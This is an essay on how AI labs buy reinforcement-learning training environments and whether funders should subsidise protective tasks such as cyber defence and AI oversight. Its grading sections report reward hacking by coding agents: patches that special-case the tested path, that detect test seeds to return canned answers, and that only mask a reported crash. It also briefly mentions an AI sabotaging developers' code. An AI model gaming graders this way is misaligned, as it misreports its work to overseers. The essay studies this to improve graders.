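# Commercial demand and reinforcement-learning environments for protective tasks

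## Training environments and the argument in outline

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, make these attempts in training environments, which are simulated settings such as a code repository, a copy of an office application or a small computer network. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, build some of these environments themselves and buy others from specialised vendors. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major recent gains in capability to growth in this kind of training.

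One argument about public policy and philanthropy is that labs pay for environments that teach skills they can sell, so skills that mostly benefit people who do not pay, such as defending a small hospital's network or checking a public claim, get less training than they are worth. On this argument, a funder could do some good by paying for the missing environments. Judging it requires some knowledge of what an environment contains and how training uses its scores.

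### How scored attempts change a model

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine what text it is likely to produce next. In training, the model gets an instruction and a set of actions it may take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and works until it finishes or runs out of steps. A grader then gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. The grader can be a program that runs tests or a second language model that marks the work against a rubric. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the sequences of actions that earned high reward more likely.

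Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment start-ups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They define an environment as the available actions plus the context that determines what those actions do. A task is one instruction inside the environment, together with the grader that scores the attempt. People in the industry use these terms loosely. A copy of a spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

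The model usually attempts the same task several times, because a common family of algorithms learns by comparison. The standard example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Suppose the model makes G attempts, of which k succeed, and that a success scores 1 and a failure 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the resulting update points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, with a strength of

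σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

With eight attempts, σ is 0.5 when four succeed and about 0.33 when one does. It is zero when none or all succeed, which leaves the algorithm with no successes to reinforce or no failures to discourage. Hard tasks are affected most. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and the computing used on them will contribute nothing to training.

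*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test, in which the experimenters trained only on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the remaining update came mainly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Some methods partly avoid the problem by discarding groups of attempts with identical scores and drawing new ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another partial solution, which extracts a signal from such groups using the model's uncertainty at each word.

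Buyers have turned this into a purchasing rule. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. An environment's value therefore changes as models improve, and anyone who subsidises environments has to take that into account. An environment that suits this year's model may be useless for the next, and a task that no model can solve today may become valuable after more training.

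### One task from start to score

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a flaw catalogued as CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, a lightweight version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby compiles a program into simpler instructions, then runs them on a virtual machine. When a function call has up to 14 arguments (input values), the compiler lays them out one by one; when it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into a list. In one kind of assignment, the compiler compares against the wrong number and leaves 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine still handles 15 arguments as a list, so it treats an ordinary value as the list's address. It then reads memory it should not access, and the program crashes.

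To turn this into a task, a builder places the vulnerable code in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, along with the tools for compiling and running it. The model receives the crash report, an input that triggers the crash, and an instruction to repair the code. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead words its instructions as users' complaints, which is closer to how such work arrives in practice. The model reads and edits files, recompiles the code and tries things out. When it stops, the grader runs.

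The graders in *CVE-Factory* have two parts. A vulnerability test must fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. A functional test must pass on both, so that a model cannot earn the reward by deleting the feature that contained the flaw. Before a task goes into use, the pipeline runs both tests on the original code and again after a known repair, to confirm that the flaw is present and that the tests can detect its removal.

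Mruby's developers fixed the compiler. An AI agent (a model equipped with tools) instead added, at the point of the crash, a check that stops if the value is not a list. This removed the reported crash, but a similar assignment to a different type of data still read out of bounds. Also, when the first argument happened to be a list, the program treated it as the whole set of arguments and continued with the wrong values. A grader that only replayed the reported crash would have given this patch full marks.

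Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks with a stricter grader. It tries many variants of the crashing input, compares the program's output on ordinary inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and runs the project's own tests. The three best agents passed the single-crash check on more than 97% of tasks but passed full grading on only 57 to 59%. *P2Patch* (2026) similarly found that in 41% of runs, an attacking agent found a second way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the first.

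Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task's author intended. Some cases are blatant. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the data behind an openly released coding model and found one patch that made an exception for the exact path the test checked, and another that detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Rajan puts wrong fixes at 6.9% of 873 rewarded attempts in that data, though AI models made the final judgements without human review.

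Rajan also set models to attack 49 tasks from a widely used coding benchmark. An older model found a patch that passed but behaved differently from the correct one on 22.4% of tasks, and a newer model did so on 57.8%. Some of those differences are harmless. The figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs that the problem report mentions. By either measure, a grader good enough for one generation of models may fail with the next. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking first among the marks of quality.

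### From evaluations to protective tasks

An evaluation, or benchmark, measures what a model can do, and it needs the same parts as an environment: a setting, an instruction and a grader. Training uses the resulting score to update the model's weights, whereas an evaluation only reports it. Will Brown of the environment company Prime Intellect said in a talk for AI Engineer that the two are "really the same thing". Luo and colleagues used one pipeline to make both a benchmark of 190 tasks and more than 1,000 training environments, although they trained their model to imitate recorded solutions instead of using reinforcement learning.

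The equivalence is limited because training needs many more tasks than testing does, over a range of difficulty, and graders that hold up when a model repeatedly searches for loopholes. A task also becomes less useful as a test once its answer is in the training data. On an older benchmark of publicly known flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes.

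BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, bases a proposal on this connection. It estimates that about half of the evaluations that labs publish with new models measure general ability and the other half measure dangerous abilities, such as helping with bioweapons. It calls for a third kind, covering safety research, cyber defence, pandemic preparedness and the accuracy of public information, and notes that designing a good evaluation is most of the work of building an environment. It suggests finding suitable tasks by having models reproduce finished safety projects and noting where they fail, or by asking researchers to log every problem they have with AI tools for a couple of weeks.

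Most of what BlueDot has in mind are protective tasks, meaning work whose main value is to prevent harm or error, such as patching software, checking claims or reviewing an AI system's conduct. This definition is based on what the work accomplishes, not on who pays for it or whether someone could misuse the skill, and both of those questions make borderline tasks hard to classify.

Spotting fraudulent card payments is a protective task because it prevents harm. But a bank that wants a model to do this has good reason to pay for the training environment without a subsidy, since it bears much of the loss from fraud and keeps much of the benefit of stopping it. The case for subsidy concerns only tasks that are both protective and underfunded.

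A paid penetration test is harder to classify. The client hires someone to break into its own systems to find weaknesses, so the purpose is protective but the skill is an attacker's. Environments often combine attack and defence. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) grades agents on finding flaws, exploiting them and patching them, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *Bugcrowd launches RL environments for AI security training* that the security company Bugcrowd sells model developers environments covering the same tasks. A break-in doesn't make a system safer until someone fixes the flaw, so it makes sense to draw the line at repair and count a task as protective if its grader rewards a fix, or at least a report that lets the owner make one. BlueDot draws the line in much the same place, asking for work that goes beyond penetration testing to defending networks, detecting intrusions and patching.

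Vaccine design aims to prevent harm, but it involves several quite different tasks. BlueDot's sample task, ranking the ten most relevant earlier papers for a new pathogen's genome, is close to ordinary research skill. Designing candidate vaccines is more specific, sometimes profitable, and closer to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. BlueDot warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". It gives better Python programming as an example of a general skill, and contrasts it with better use of TransformerLens, a library for examining a model's inner workings, which removes a particular obstacle to safety research. It makes more sense to apply the label "protective" to individual tasks than to a whole field.

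### The order in which capabilities arrive

The case for paying for such tasks comes from a broader idea, that the order in which AI applications arrive matters and that outsiders can influence it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, March 2025) concedes that valuable applications will mostly appear soon after they become possible, and that nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. It may be possible to speed up obviously profitable applications by weeks or a few months, and those with weaker incentives by many months or even years.

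Even a short lead can matter when capabilities change quickly, because it may determine whether a tool that reduces a risk exists before the capability that creates the risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list good datasets and robust ways of scoring tasks among the ways to speed up such tools, since a score permits automated learning and gives developers a target. They also see a political advantage, because one group can speed up a helpful application on its own, while holding back a dangerous one may require wide agreement.

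In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang. It describes AI progress as path-dependent, meaning that what people build first shapes what comes later. The same ability can be used to break into a system or to find and patch its flaws, and nothing in computer science or economics guarantees that defence will keep pace with attack. The paper adds that markets tend to undersupply public goods, whose benefits reach people who have not paid.

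IFP's companion essay *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) comes closer to training environments. Krier and Wang argue that labs steer development by the benchmarks they want to score well on, and that industry favours benchmarks that make products more viable. They propose a government office to commission evaluations in neglected areas, including cyber defence and the study of models' inner workings. As evidence that targets matter, they cite FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of its launch. The timing fits their view, but general progress could have produced the same rise.

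### The six premises

Forethought and IFP wrote about applications, datasets and benchmarks in general. The argument about environments applies their reasoning to one input, and it holds only if all of the following are true.

1. What models become good at depends partly on which environments exist. The evidence comes from training on particular kinds of protective work, in "Defending organisations that cannot pay", "Accuracy, calibration and sound judgement" and "Overseeing AI systems".
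2. Labs and vendors build environments where they expect revenue. "What labs pay environment builders for" tests this against contracts, prices and the mix of tasks on sale.
3. Much of the benefit of protective tasks falls on people who do not pay. "Why a valuable environment may have no buyer" sets out the economics, and the three sections on kinds of protective work supply the cases.
4. Training on paid-for tasks does not transfer well enough to close the gap. Transfer means improvement on one kind of task as a result of training on another; "Whether skills carry over between commercial, protective and harmful tasks" examines how far it reaches.
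5. Labs would use additional protective environments if somebody supplied them. "Grants and prizes for protective environments" and "Advance market commitments for protective environments" take this up, since a subsidy for environments that no lab trains on achieves little.
6. A subsidy could supply them at acceptable cost and risk. The same two sections weigh the cost, and the section on transfer weighs the danger of teaching harmful skills along the way.

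Premises 2 and 5 are in tension, because a lab that values a protective environment enough to train on it might also be willing to buy it. The argument requires that the environment be worth more to the lab than the computing and staff time needed to use it, but less than the cost of building it. BlueDot expects companies to pay, and advises would-be builders to pitch a small batch and then sell a set of about 100 problems. To the extent that BlueDot is right, premise 5 is easier to defend and there is less need for a subsidy.

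## What labs pay environment builders for

Labs seldom disclose what they train on, so most public knowledge of this market comes from the people who sell to them. Barber and Denain published the broadest account in early 2026. They held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more. These 18 people came from environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs", the trade's name for newer model developers such as the company behind the coding tool Cursor. Four others checked the findings for plausibility. Barber and Denain quote their interviewees anonymously and give no breakdown of spending by domain. Their ranking of domains therefore rests on the impressions of people in the trade, many of whom have products to sell.

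### From mathematics to office work

Mathematics and coding environments came first. A maths problem needs only an answer to check, not a simulated application, and code often comes with tests. Interviewees said these environments were still the most plentiful, but expected growth mainly in coding and in office work, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating a customer's record. Coding environments have also become more like a programmer's daily work, with a ticket tracker and an editor alongside the code. One founder expected office workflows to "explode" in 2026 because labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

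The founder said that labs want skills customers will pay for and tasks a grader can score. Premise 2 is about payment, but ease of grading alone could produce a similar pattern of purchases.

Maths helps to separate the two explanations. Solving textbook problems earns a lab very little, yet labs bought maths tasks in bulk, most likely because they were cheap to make and easy to score. Some interviewees now think demand for maths may be shrinking, and one founder said that maths tasks transfer to other skills less well than some other tasks do. Labs seem to have started with tasks they could easily grade, then moved towards commercially useful ones as grading other kinds of work became practical.

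Prime Intellect has a public list of environments it pays bounties for. The ones Barber and Denain mention include existing benchmarks, textbook questions, the use of outside software tools, and AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible. Little of this resembles work that a paying customer would hand over. But the list shows what one company wants from open-source contributors, and labs may buy quite different things.

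### Prices

The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviewees, except the figure for an ordinary website, which they take from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| What a lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
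| A contract with a vendor | often six to seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

At these rates, 1,000 tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million, not including the environment around them. Many charitable foundations could afford that. The lab also pays for the computing used to train on each task, which one vendor estimates costs more than the task itself.

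An employee of one start-up said that requests for training environments were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Someone who follows BlueDot's route and starts with an evaluation would therefore find a much larger market by adapting it for training.

Prices in China are for a slightly different product. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the country's data vendors, gives 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $140 to $430) for one recording of a user's actions in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Chinese labs have begun to calculate the return on these purchases by running ablations, in which they train with and without a vendor's data and compare the results. They have also blacklisted vendors whose data was messy. A lab that buys this way pays for improvement on what it measures, so a set of tasks on detecting network intrusions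 would show no return if the lab's tests covered only coding and spreadsheets.

### Environments beside computing

In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is the best-known figure for a single lab's spending, but it may differ from what the company actually spent. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would pay for a million tasks.

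Labs still spend much less on environments than on computing. Barber and Denain compare spending on environments with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure in 2025. That leaves about $5.3 billion for everything else, presumably including salaries, marketing and purchased environments.

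Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's internal use of its models. That is almost $12 billion a year, so the $1 billion under discussion would be about a twelfth of it.

Estimates for the whole market conflict. The research firm Gartner forecasts that spending on AI data will grow from under $1 billion in 2025 to almost $6.5 billion in 2027, according to Inc. Russia's retelling of a Business Insider article. But Kourabi and Patel put the 2024 revenue of a single data contractor, Scale AI, at more than $1.4 billion, so Gartner must be using a narrower definition of spending. Neither figure separates environments from other kinds of training data. The market's growth is clearer than its size,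 as Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments.

If environments cost so little relative to computing, a lab could easily afford a few thousand protective tasks, so a tight budget would not explain a shortage of them. Labs may give these tasks low priority, or too few people may be able to build them well. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a shortage of capable builders across the whole trade. One founder said that the firm's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the quality customers required. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. This complicates the case for subsidy, because a charity that pays for protective tasks may have to compete for the same few competent builders with labs that can outbid it.

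### The vendors of 2026

If labs buy environments where they expect revenue, the start-ups that grow should be those that copy work businesses already pay people to do. Most of the start-ups that raised money in 2026 fit this pattern. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that builds environments only for finance. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers, and put annualised revenue in the "mid-eight figures", or about $50 million. If those four labs account for most of that revenue, they pay an average of over $10 million each per year for finance environments alone. This is consistent with what the founder told Barber and Denain, that contracts often run to seven figures a quarter or more, but Wu is the only source for the revenue and the customer list.

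Plato simulates jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs simulates whole companies, with their codebases, support tickets, email and Slack conversations (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Deeptune, which also simulates workplaces, raised $43 million in March and agreed four months later to be acquired by Mercor, a much larger company that supplies expert-made training data.

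The data company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on businesses' internal records, which it resells to labs. It pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the records of one medium-sized company. In one version of the product, it turns a company's data as of a chosen date into a simulation, so that a model starts work in the middle of the firm's existing projects and correspondence. Sellers so far include a recruitment firm and a marketing agency.

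These companies became known by raising money, and investors look for large markets. If a two-person company were selling tasks for water utilities, it would not get the same press coverage. The funding announcements are good evidence of where investors expect labs to spend, but weaker evidence that labs spend nothing elsewhere.

Demand for environments nonetheless closely matches the labs' own sources of income. Much of Anthropic's growth in 2026 came from businesses using its Claude models to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and Barber and Denain's interviewees saw the most demand for environments in the same two areas. But current revenue is also partly a result of earlier training. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* attributes the company's steady flow of business customers to its early decision to train for coding.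 A skill may therefore look unprofitable only because no lab has yet made a model good at it. If that is true of a protective skill, a subsidy might need to last only until a model performs well enough to attract customers.

Commercial demand also produces some protective training as a by-product. Plato's graders check both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules. A company that lets an agent handle payroll wants it to follow the rules for the company's own benefit, but people outside the company also benefit if the training makes the agent follow rules in other work.

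### How quickly environments go out of date

Wu estimates that Halluminate must roughly double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful for training the best models. Added complexity can mean longer sequences of actions, harder reasoning or more files. In one task from a benchmark the company released in August 2026, an agent has to mark up a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent must find the latest instructions and leave alone any clauses not meant to change. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% over the benchmark's 88 tasks.

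At Wu's rate, an environment would need to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. Nobody has defined a unit of complexity, and Wu has a reason to stress the increase because Halluminate sells help in keeping up with it. It is still plausible that environments need to become more complex, because training on a task that a model always solves teaches it nothing. The blogger andersonbcdefg, writing to discourage people from founding environment companies, goes further and argues that an environment's value falls toward zero once models have the skill it teaches, because they can then generate cheap training data for that skill themselves.

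Protective tasks stay useful only if someone keeps paying for new versions. Halluminate can rebuild its environments twice a year because four labs keep paying it. If a charity funds a set of tasks on hospital networks and then moves on, nobody has a reason to make the tasks harder, and they could be useless for frontier training within a year or so. A gap between commercial and protective environments could therefore reopen after a one-off grant closes it.

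### A handful of buyers

Much of the trade depends on very few customers. Halluminate deliberately sells to a small group of frontier labs and has postponed selling to other kinds of customer. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports a similar dependence at one of the largest suppliers. A single customer's decision can hurt a supplier. Huxiu reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a leak of four terabytes of data.

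A specialised product can sell in a market with thousands of buyers even if few of them want it. Suppose each buyer has a 2% chance of wanting a particular kind of protective environment, independently of the others. The chance that at least one wants it is nearly 100% with 500 buyers but about 10% with five. Real labs also compete for the same business customers and try to match one another's results, so their preferences are not independent, and the range of environments they want is narrower still.

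The price of exclusivity adds to the effect. If an exclusive sale brings in four to five times the ordinary price, a vendor earns as much from one exclusive sale as from ordinary sales to four or five labs. A set of tasks priced at $100,000 earns $400,000 if four labs buy it, but only $100,000 if a single lab buys it without exclusivity. Vendors will therefore favour subjects that several labs want, or that one lab will pay extra to keep from competitors. Defensive skills that benefit everyone are unlikely to attract exclusive sales, since a lab gains little by denying them to a rival.

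Having few buyers can also help. If one lab's safety team gets a budget, it can create a market for a new kind of task with a single contract, and a vendor needs to persuade only a few people. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also invested in both Halluminate and Bespoke Labs, so vendors should learn quickly when labs want something different.

The number of buyers is growing. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identified at least nine American companies supplying Chinese labs and estimated the total at roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, only part of which was environments. It lists coding, cybersecurity, finance, law and biology as example domains. The additional buyers have not obviously made demand more varied, although cybersecurity and biology include protective work and some vendors specialise in security.

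### Profit or ease of grading

Many commercially valuable skills also lack environments. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in 2026 to sell training data because he believes labs will have to spend more than $100 billion on it over the coming years. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* quotes his view that most work is "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment". Even with a recording of an expert doing a job well, it is hard to tell whether a different approach would have turned out better or worse. Ho's first products cover everyday laboratory work and data analysis in biology. A leading model of mid-2026 succeeded at the data analysis about 30% of the time. Drug companies would pay for both skills, so a lack of customers cannot explain a shortage of environments for them.

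Ho profits if labs agree with this observation, but it fits the history of maths and coding. It also means that a shortage of protective environments would not by itself show that labs neglect unprofitable tasks. For example, judgments about whether a news report misleads its readers are hard to grade, so labs might avoid that task even if it were lucrative.

Tasks that are easy to grade but have no paying customer can help distinguish the two explanations. Repairing a known flaw in software that volunteers maintain comes close, because a builder can test the repair automatically and the volunteers have no money. Revenue matters less than premise 2 implies if labs train heavily on such repairs, but it matters a good deal if they pass them over for gradable tasks that sell. The answer also affects the remedy. Where nobody knows how to score the tasks, paying for more of them will achieve little,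 and it would be better to pay for research on graders.

### What labs build for themselves

Labs also build many environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" as labs enlarged their own data teams. Building in-house lets labs avoid the vendor's margin, keep their training priorities secret, and use their own expertise in subjects such as AI research. They tend to outsource laborious work. Kourabi and Patel explain that copying websites takes a lot of routine software engineering, which would slow the labs down. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that labs build environments themselves but turn to vendors because the work is so complex, according to Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments*.

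The visible market is thus a skewed sample of what labs train on. It will contain many copies of office software and few environments for tasks like catching an AI system that is sabotaging its own developers' code. A lab that wanted such an environment would probably build it in-house, since the task requires knowledge of AI research and reveals something about the lab's weaknesses. Even sellers know only partly how labs use their environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the firm's environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing examples to imitate.

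What earns revenue may also shape the environments that companies build in-house. A company like Cursor can turn its users' activity into training tasks, which will resemble what those users do. Labs also work with product companies. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with the shopping and payments companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks, though they do not know the details.

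Labs have motives besides revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. This duty gives its managers a reason to pay for protective training that earns nothing, but outsiders cannot infer from it how much of that training the company pays for. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing* notes that a draft of the prospectus did not disclose what the company spends on safety research.

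The evidence therefore supports Premise 2 fairly well as a claim about what labs buy, but leaves it largely unproven as a claim about everything they train on. Expected revenue strongly influences purchases, alongside ease of grading and the labs' interest in automating their own research. How much the uncertainty matters depends on the task. Outsiders can build an environment for defending a school's network about as well as a lab can, so its absence from vendors' catalogues is some evidence of a real gap. For environments for overseeing AI systems, the same absence is much weaker evidence, and a funder would benefit from asking the labs what they already have before paying for more.

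## Why a valuable environment may have no buyer

Premise 3 is that much of the benefit of protective tasks goes to people who do not pay. The reasons they do not pay vary, and an environment can also be missing for a reason unrelated to payment.

### Four causes of a shortage

A public good is something that one person's use does not diminish and from which a supplier cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, traces this two-part definition to the economist Richard Musgrave, and the formal theory to a very short paper that Paul Samuelson published in 1954. With an ordinary good such as bread, a baker should make another loaf if some buyer values it at more than it costs. With national defence, everyone consumes the same unit at once, so the benefits add up. It is worth supplying more as long as

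b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

where b₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, b₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, and c is its cost. A market has trouble finding this point, because people who can enjoy the good without paying gain by understating what it is worth to them. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's term for this, "false signals".

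An environment that trains AI to check published science may have no buyer. Everyone who relies on research gains from knowing which findings hold up, but each can wait for someone else to pay for the checking. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) says markets alone probably would not produce AI that automatically replicates studies.

A positive externality is a benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller. In this case there is a paying customer, but one who buys too little. A company that removes malicious software from its servers protects itself and also strangers whom the attackers would have reached through those servers. It will spend up to the amount of its own expected losses and ignore the strangers' losses.

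In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) argues, roughly, that companies will fix AI failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that serve customers badly or self-driving cars that crash. Kraprayoon expects them to do too little about failures that arise when many AI agents interact, partly because it is unclear who would be liable.

A buyer may be unable to pay for protection even when none of the benefit goes to strangers. A small hospital may keep nearly all the benefit of a well-defended network, and a seller can easily refuse to serve it, but the hospital has no money for the service. Many economists would call this a distribution problem, not a market failure, because market demand depends on how much money people have as well as what they want. In Samuelson's model, under some technical conditions, a competitive economy with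 only private goods would reach the best outcome if a government first moved money to the right people.

If nobody can reliably score a task, a lab cannot reinforce good attempts at it. This can prevent training even when customers are rich and would keep all the benefit.

Imagining that everyone who would benefit became rich helps to tell these causes apart. The hospital would buy protection, which would give labs a reason to train for hospital networks. But the readers of scientific papers would still wait for one another to pay, and the company would still ignore the strangers. The ungradable task would also remain ungradable, unless someone used the new money to find a way to score it.

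Each case needs a different remedy. A funder could pay for the hospital's AI services and let the lab commission its own environments, though Samuelson accepted that supplying a service directly can be better when ideal transfers of money aren't possible. For the company, a partial subsidy or a law making it liable for strangers' losses might be enough. A government or foundation needs to pay for scientific replication on everyone's behalf. If a task can't be graded, researchers must first work out how to grade it.

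### Where the public good lies

An unpublished environment is what economists call a club good, something that many can share but that a seller can withhold. Many labs can share it because its files cost almost nothing to copy and one lab's training does not use them up. Vendors can easily withhold the files from a lab that has not paid, and a lab can pay extra to keep them from its rivals. The environment itself becomes a public good in the full sense only if its owner publishes it.

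Labs can also withhold the trained skill. They sell access to their models by subscription or by usage, and can cut off anyone who stops paying. Each answer also uses computing power that could have served another customer. The main exception is a model whose weights anyone can download.

The benefits that nobody can charge for come later, when people use the skill. Suppose a volunteer uses a model to repair a flaw in a widely used software library. Everyone who runs a program built on that library is now safer, including people who have never heard of it. The lab earns at most the volunteer's subscription, and neither the lab nor the volunteer can charge the others who benefit.

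Samuelson's early critics objected that few of the things governments provide are as purely public as national defence. Samuelson agreed, and suggested treating most real cases as blends of public and private goods. A protective environment is one such blend. Vendors have adequate ways to charge labs, so stronger copyright or stricter contracts for vendors would do little about a shortage. But the lab cannot charge the people who benefit, so it has little reason to pay the vendor.

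### How much of the value a lab can keep

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect a market economy to spend too little on research. Research is risky, the inventor can capture only part of its value, and knowledge can serve any number of users once it exists. The third creates a dilemma, because any price above zero excludes some people who would have benefited, while a price of zero leaves the inventor no reward.

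Arrow also observed that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Sets of tasks are somewhat similar, because a lab finds out whether a set improves its model by training on it, and by then it has the files. Arrow thought that buyers might instead go by the average value of similar information in the past. Labs have years of experience with coding tasks, but perhaps none with tasks on defending a water utility, so they may turn down a set that would have been worth buying. Vendors can reduce this problem by offering a sample batch.

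Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly as an input to other research. A new method of grading fits this description better than a set of tasks. Once a lab has shown how to score, say, the fairness of a summary, rivals may be able to copy the idea from a published paper or learn it from a departing employee. So public-good problems could be one reason some graders are missing.

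Nordhaus later estimated, in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), that American firms' profits from their innovations were a minuscule fraction of the total benefit to society. His 2004 working paper on the same subject estimated the share at about 2.2%.

This finding gives premise 3 only limited support because it describes innovation in general, including products that sold very well. An AI model that writes better spreadsheet formulas is also worth far more to its users than they pay for it. If labs keep a few per cent of the value of everything they train for, the finding supports subsidies for all useful AI, not for protective tasks in particular. Premise 3 requires that labs keep a smaller share of the value of protective skills than of commercial ones. The volunteer's repair and the penniless hospital make this plausible in particular cases, but neither Arrow nor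 Nordhaus measured it.

### The lab's calculation

A simple model shows when a small share leads to a missing environment. Let V be the total benefit to everyone from training on the environment, compared with not training on it. Let s be the share of V that the lab can turn into revenue, after the cost of serving customers. C is the cost of building the environment and K is the cost of the computing used to train on it. A lab that pays for everything goes ahead if

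sV > C + K

but society gains whenever

V > C + K

The environment is worth having and yet has no buyer if V is greater than C + K while sV is smaller.

Suppose a vendor offers 500 tasks on defending the networks of small hospitals. At $1,000 a task, well within the range that labs report paying, C is $0.5 million. At $2,400 of computing per task, a figure examined below, K is $1.2 million. The values of V ($20 million) and s (5%) are invented for this example.

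The lab expects revenue of $1.0 million against costs of $1.7 million, so it declines, although society would have been $18.3 million better off. It would still decline if a charity paid for the tasks and gave them away, because the computing alone costs more than the lab expects to earn.

Premise 5, that labs would use additional protective environments if somebody supplied them, is therefore true only within limits. With these costs and this V, a free environment changes the lab's decision only if s is between 6% and 8.5%. Below that range the lab leaves the environment unused, and above it the lab would have bought the environment without the charity's money. If s is 5%, the charity would have to pay for the tasks and also either contribute a little over $0.2 million towards computing or raise the lab's revenue by an equivalent amount, for example by buying the service for hospitals. Either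 way, the total would be about $0.7 million.

Selling the same tasks to several labs doesn't solve the problem. Four labs could split the $0.5 million, but each would still have to spend $1.2 million on its own computing, and they would compete for the same few paying hospitals.

V is the hardest of these quantities to estimate and is easy to overstate. It should include only benefits that would not otherwise occur. If ordinary training on commercial code already gave a model nine-tenths of the skill's value, V would fall from $20 million to $2 million. Society's net gain would then be only $0.3 million, and a funder would have to put in $1.6 million to get it. If the next generation of models would acquire the skill anyway, V likewise covers only the benefits in the months before then. If V is less than $1.7 million, the lab is right to decline, so a missing environment is not in itself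 evidence that the market has failed.

If a hospital already subscribes and would pay no more for a model that defends networks better, the improvement earns the lab nothing from that hospital. Arrow made a related point about monopolists, who gain less from an invention than a newcomer would because it partly replaces profits they already have. In a competitive market, however, a lab may train on security tasks to win customers from a rival that would have served them almost as well. Its revenue from the training could then be large compared with the benefit to society.

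### What it costs to train on a task

The figure of $2,400 a task is a forecast, made in August 2025, of what training would cost about a year later. It comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of the environment vendor Mechanize. Barber and Denain later repeated the figure, which may have made it look like a description of current spending. Computing costs depend on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The calculation is as follows.

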